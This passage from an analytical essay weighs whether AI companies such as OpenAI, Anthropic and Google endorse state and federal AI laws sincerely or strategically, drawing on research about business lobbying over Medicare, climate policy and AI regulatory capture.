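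Some endorsements carry risk for the company. OpenAI took some risk by endorsing Illinois's SB 315 before the vote, because its support could have helped pass a law that it would then have to obey. Meta praised SB 53 after the legislature had passed it, so its praise carried much less risk. Vormedal and Meckling note that insincere endorsements are also risky because watchdog groups can expose them.

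### Reading positions taken under pressure

Political scientists have argued for decades about a similar puzzle in the history of the American welfare state, where business groups often supported new social programmes shortly before they became law. Some scholars, notably Peter Swenson, concluded that employers wanted the programmes. Large firms that already paid for pensions, for example, might have wanted the state to take over the cost so that they could compete with smaller firms that paid nothing.

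Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, objected that a group's position often reflects what it thinks it can get, which they called "the problem of preferences". Suppose an employer wants no pension law, but the legislature is choosing between a generous one and a modest one. An observer can infer from the employer's support for the modest law that it dislikes the generous one more, but not whether it wanted any pension law.

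Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, agreed with Hacker and Pierson and proposed that researchers trace how a group's stated position changes over time and between audiences. If the position changes whenever the political odds change, it is probably strategic.

His case was Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. In 1960, with liberals gaining strength in Congress, the American Medical Association (AMA) and business groups backed a modest medical aid programme for the poor, hoping to reduce demand for anything larger. After the Democrats won the 1964 election by a landslide, some version of Medicare was almost certain to pass. The AMA drafted an alternative called Eldercare and spent nearly $1 million advertising it. A leading Republican, John Byrnes, proposed voluntary insurance that would cover doctors' visits. The National Association of Manufacturers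 said industry could "strongly" support this kind of provision.

Broockman used private papers, recorded telephone calls and minutes of closed committee meetings to argue that the manufacturers, the Chamber of Commerce and their allies in Congress had opposed Medicare throughout. Someone who read only the statements from 1965 might conclude that business favoured it.

The tactic also backfired. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the committee, unexpectedly combined the government's plan with both alternatives, and Congress passed a much larger programme than its opponents had feared. A legislator can therefore make use of an insincere endorsement by taking it literally. If an AI company proposes outside audits as a substitute for something stricter, a bill's author can accept the audits and keep the stricter provision too.

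Swenson disagrees with this reading. His *Misrepresented Interests* (2018) argues that scholars have wrongly dismissed business support for moderate reforms as camouflage, and have inferred businesses' views from the official positions of national associations. He found that businesses were deeply divided over health care. His warning applies to AI, where TechNet or the Chamber of Commerce may oppose a bill that some of its members like.

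Broockman also explains that a company may hide its preference for a bill over the status quo if it thinks legislators will make further concessions. It can do this with a "support if amended" letter or by opposing the bill outright. OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 therefore doesn't prove that the company preferred to have no law, although a company bargaining for concessions would normally name the ones it wanted.

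Hacker and Pierson also argue that American businesses were strongest when states made social policy, because a state that imposed costs on employers risked losing them to its neighbours. By 1929 only six states had pension laws, which supported about 1,000 people nationwide. This argument seems at first not to fit AI, because it implies that AI companies should want states to regulate them, yet most have asked for federal rules.

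One likely reason is that the threat to leave is weaker for AI. A developer can move its offices out of California, but it would still want to sell to Californians, and a state can regulate what companies sell there. Another is that the federal government has been less willing than California to regulate AI. A company may therefore prefer one level of government more because it expects a milder law there than because it thinks that government is more competent to regulate.

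Businesses sincerely supported some early social laws. Hacker and Pierson cite a 1910 survey in which 95 per cent of employers favoured automatic compensation for workplace accidents, largely because lawsuits over injuries were expensive and unpredictable. AI developers have a similar reason to want clear liability rules. But the compensation laws paid injured workers, whereas Illinois's SB 3444 would have limited developers' liability without setting up payments to victims.

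### Evidence from climate policy

Climate policy has a longer record than AI regulation, and researchers can estimate what a law would have cost each company. Vormedal and Meckling studied American electricity, oil and car companies from the mid-1990s to 2020. They classified a company's support for a policy as "sincere" if it served the company's economic interests and "strategic" if it didn't. They also checked whether each company took the same position in different settings.

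In the 1990s almost all of these companies opposed climate policy. By 2009, when the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, many had changed sides. Duke Energy generated nearly 70 per cent of its electricity from coal, and American Electric Power 84 per cent, yet both came to support such a scheme, as did the oil companies BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips. Most of these companies joined a coalition whose draft became the model for the bill.

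Vormedal and Meckling concluded that these companies' support was strategic. The companies had good reason to expect something worse than the bill, because the Supreme Court had cleared the way for the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate emissions itself, and several states were setting up their own schemes. Duke's chief executive, Jim Rogers, said that when a parade forms in Washington, a company can let itself be walked over or "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours". The companies also insisted on free permits, opposed any proposal to auction them, and stayed in associations that were working against the bill.

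By contrast, Exelon and Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) both left the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in protest at its opposition to regulating emissions. Exelon, which generated over 90 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, expected to gain the equivalent of 36 per cent of its operating income from the bill. PG&E expected a gain of 8 per cent.

Vormedal and Meckling expect sincere support to last longer, because strategic support can turn back into opposition when the political climate changes. But they define sincerity by a company's financial interests, not its honesty. Exelon counts as sincere because it stood to profit, partly at the expense of competitors that burned coal. In the terms used for AI above, that looks at least as much like an attempt to burden rivals as a disinterested wish for good rules. Their method could also misclassify a coal company whose managers had honestly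 changed their minds.

Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, tested the idea of burdening rivals more directly. In her model two firms compete, and regulation raises each firm's cost of producing one more unit. A well-prepared firm has a high value of F, so its costs rise less. Its profit is

(α + rγ)² ÷ 9, where γ = 1/F(rival) − 2/F(own)

Here α is the level of demand and r is the strictness of the regulation. A firm's profit rises with regulation only if γ is positive, which requires the firm to be more than twice as well prepared as its rival. Suppose α is 10 and the rival's preparedness, F, is 1. Without regulation, each firm earns about 11.1. If r rises to 3, a firm with an F of 3 earns 13.4 and its rival only 2.8. A firm with an F of 1.5 is still better prepared than its rival, but its profit falls to 9 because the extra cost outweighs the customers it gains.

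Kennard then looked at which publicly traded American companies had lobbied for the 2009 climate bill. She estimated the bill's cost to a company's competitors from the share of them located in areas that relied heavily on coal or contained coal reserves. A company whose competitors faced costs one standard deviation above the average was about 70 per cent more likely to lobby in favour, relative to the base rate. The emissions of the company's own area made little difference. Kennard warns that these results are only correlations. Missing data also reduced the sample from 8,216 companies to 2,722 in one analysis and 531 in the other.

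A larger problem is that her coding relied on public statements to determine which side a company lobbied on. She counted a company as lobbying in favour if it reported lobbying and had publicly supported the bill. US lobbying reports don't include positions, so a company that praised the bill in public and tried to weaken it in private would have counted as a supporter. Her results help explain who endorses regulation, but not whether endorsers lobby as they say they will.

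Individual cases support the same mechanism. Xcel Energy opposed Colorado's renewable energy standard in 2004. It then found that the standard hurt its competitors' ageing gas plants more, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter standard.

The threat of worse rules probably applies to AI better than Kennard's mechanism does. Electricity and car companies, like AI developers, feared having to follow differing state laws, and that fear made them more willing to accept federal rules. Kennard's model concerns costs that rise with every unit sold, whereas most of the cost of an AI safety law is fixed, such as writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor. In her model, a fixed cost would not move customers between firms that stay in the market. An AI safety law would affect competition mainly if it kept some firms out of the market or delayed one developer's models more than another's.

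Researchers also can't estimate an AI developer's compliance costs from public data, as they can for power plants. This makes it much harder to tell which laws are in a developer's interest, so it is more practical to check whether the developer says the same thing to different audiences.

### Studies of regulatory capture in AI

Research on AI lobbying has mostly catalogued tactics, which doesn't explain why companies use them. In the largest recent example, Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of "corporate capture", including lobbying, private meetings, political donations and officials who move to jobs in industry. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

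Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection deliberately focused on capture, which researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles selected from 24,629 search results, covering three periods around AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 as coverage of those events, but this is true only of the Reuters articles.

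The difference matters because lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The forum figure reflects what the researchers had chosen to collect and the Reuters figure what a news agency reports, so neither measures how often companies lobby.

The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any mechanisms they could not agree on. This procedure is reasonable, but another team might have reached different totals.

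The study's categories are its main limitation for judging conditional endorsements. Birhane and colleagues count complaints about inconsistent rules (a uniformity condition) and arguments that regulation should wait until the technology matures (a timing condition) as narratives that justify capture. A company stalling for time and one with an honest objection could use the same words and get the same label, so the study is better evidence of which arguments are popular than of who sincerely holds them. The most common narratives were that regulation stifles innovation (16 per cent of articles) and that it is red tape (15 per cent). Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on laws.

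They also cite a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues, who interviewed policy experts about how AI companies influence regulation. The experts' answers included setting the agenda, managing information, and influencing academics and the media. Interviews can uncover tactics that never reach the news, but they record what experts believe about companies. An expert who already distrusts a company may see its endorsement as a tactic regardless of what the company does next.

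### Which explanation fits AI developers?

The claim that large developers want regulation because it would shut out small ones fits the record poorly. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, even though any start-up it covered would have had less money to comply than they did. OpenAI and Anthropic have since asked lawmakers to exempt smaller companies, the opposite of what the claim predicts.

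The idea was more plausible in 2023. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) warned that appeals for regulation from the heads of Google and OpenAI could entrench both companies, because smaller firms find it harder to pay the fixed costs of compliance. They noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had praised the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, as a model for AI. Some analysts thought the law had helped large technology companies, which could comply more easily than small ones.

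Their main example of strategic lobbying in AI was Google and Microsoft's effort to move duties in the EU AI Act from model developers to the companies using the models. This would have reduced Google's and Microsoft's duties and increased their customers', but the two companies were not asking for a barrier against new developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers in recent decades and have more often used existing rules to their advantage.

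Large developers may still want to use regulation to burden one another. Kennard's model predicts this kind of split within an industry, with the better-prepared firm supporting regulation. Anthropic is the clearest candidate, since it had a safety plan before any law required one and has favoured laws built around such plans. Exempting small companies would not reduce its advantage, because its main competitors are large.

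The best evidence against this account of Anthropic is its leaked federal bill, which let every developer choose its own evaluator and set no standards for evaluators. A company trying to burden less careful competitors would have asked for strict standards. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations fits the account better, but it also fits a sincere wish for outside checks.

OpenAI's conduct in 2024 and 2025 looks a lot like delay. It told California that Congress should regulate frontier models, then asked the federal government to override state laws without asking for binding federal ones. Delay explains its conduct in 2026 much less well, because OpenAI endorsed a binding audit law in Illinois before the vote. A sceptic could reply that the audits don't start until 2028, and that OpenAI appealed to Congress in September, when Congress had little time left to pass anything.

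Accommodation explains more of OpenAI's record. The company offered little to an administration that was not planning to regulate it, and more to states that were. Lehane gave essentially this reason when he said the states were going to regulate anyway. OpenAI's worry about a patchwork of state laws led it to support actual rules once several states had acted, as happened with the electricity companies in 2009.

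But a more durable motive could explain the same change. Vormedal and Meckling found that companies already subject to a rule often want it extended to other places, because matching rules are cheaper to follow and also bind competitors. German carmakers, for instance, lobbied for Europe-wide emissions rules after Germany had imposed its own. OpenAI had to comply with California's law from 2026, so it may now have a lasting interest in similar laws elsewhere. If so, its support should continue even if the threat of stricter laws fades.

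Anthropic's conduct in 2025 is fairly good evidence that it sincerely wants some regulation. It opposed the moratorium on state laws and asked for a federal transparency standard when Washington was hostile to both. Vormedal and Meckling's model predicts that even companies that want regulation will usually stay quiet in such conditions, because speaking up would hurt them and is unlikely to work.

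Anthropic's conduct in 2026 does less well on Broockman's test, because the bill it privately showed congressional offices was weaker than the framework it had published. The draft may have been a compromise to win votes, as Anthropic's reply to its critics implied, or it may have been closer than the framework to what Anthropic wanted. One leaked draft isn't enough to tell which, and nobody has published a comparable private draft from OpenAI or Google.

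Trade association membership is another awkward test of whether a company means what it says. Vormedal and Meckling marked oil companies down for staying in associations that opposed the climate bill and gave Exelon and PG&E credit for leaving one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all members of TechNet while it fought SB 1047. Only Anthropic's position differed much from TechNet's, so only Anthropic had an obvious reason to leave or object. A company can have other reasons to stay in a broad association, but leaving would be a credible sign of sincerity because the company would give up the benefits of membership.

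Google and Microsoft were more consistent in Europe, where most of their private requests about general-purpose models followed the condition they had stated in public. The main exception was Microsoft's request to remove independent experts from the EU's rules. The companies probably did want the condition they stated, but it also suited them, so we can't tell from their consistency alone whether they acted on principle or out of self-interest.

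The next Congress may not do much to show whether companies' endorsements reflect accommodation or sincerity. Its Democratic majorities make federal regulation more likely, and both explanations predict that companies will endorse more of it. The difference would be easier to see if Congress overrode the state laws and the pressure for new rules then eased. A company that had only been accommodating the states would then have little reason to keep asking for strong federal enforcement.
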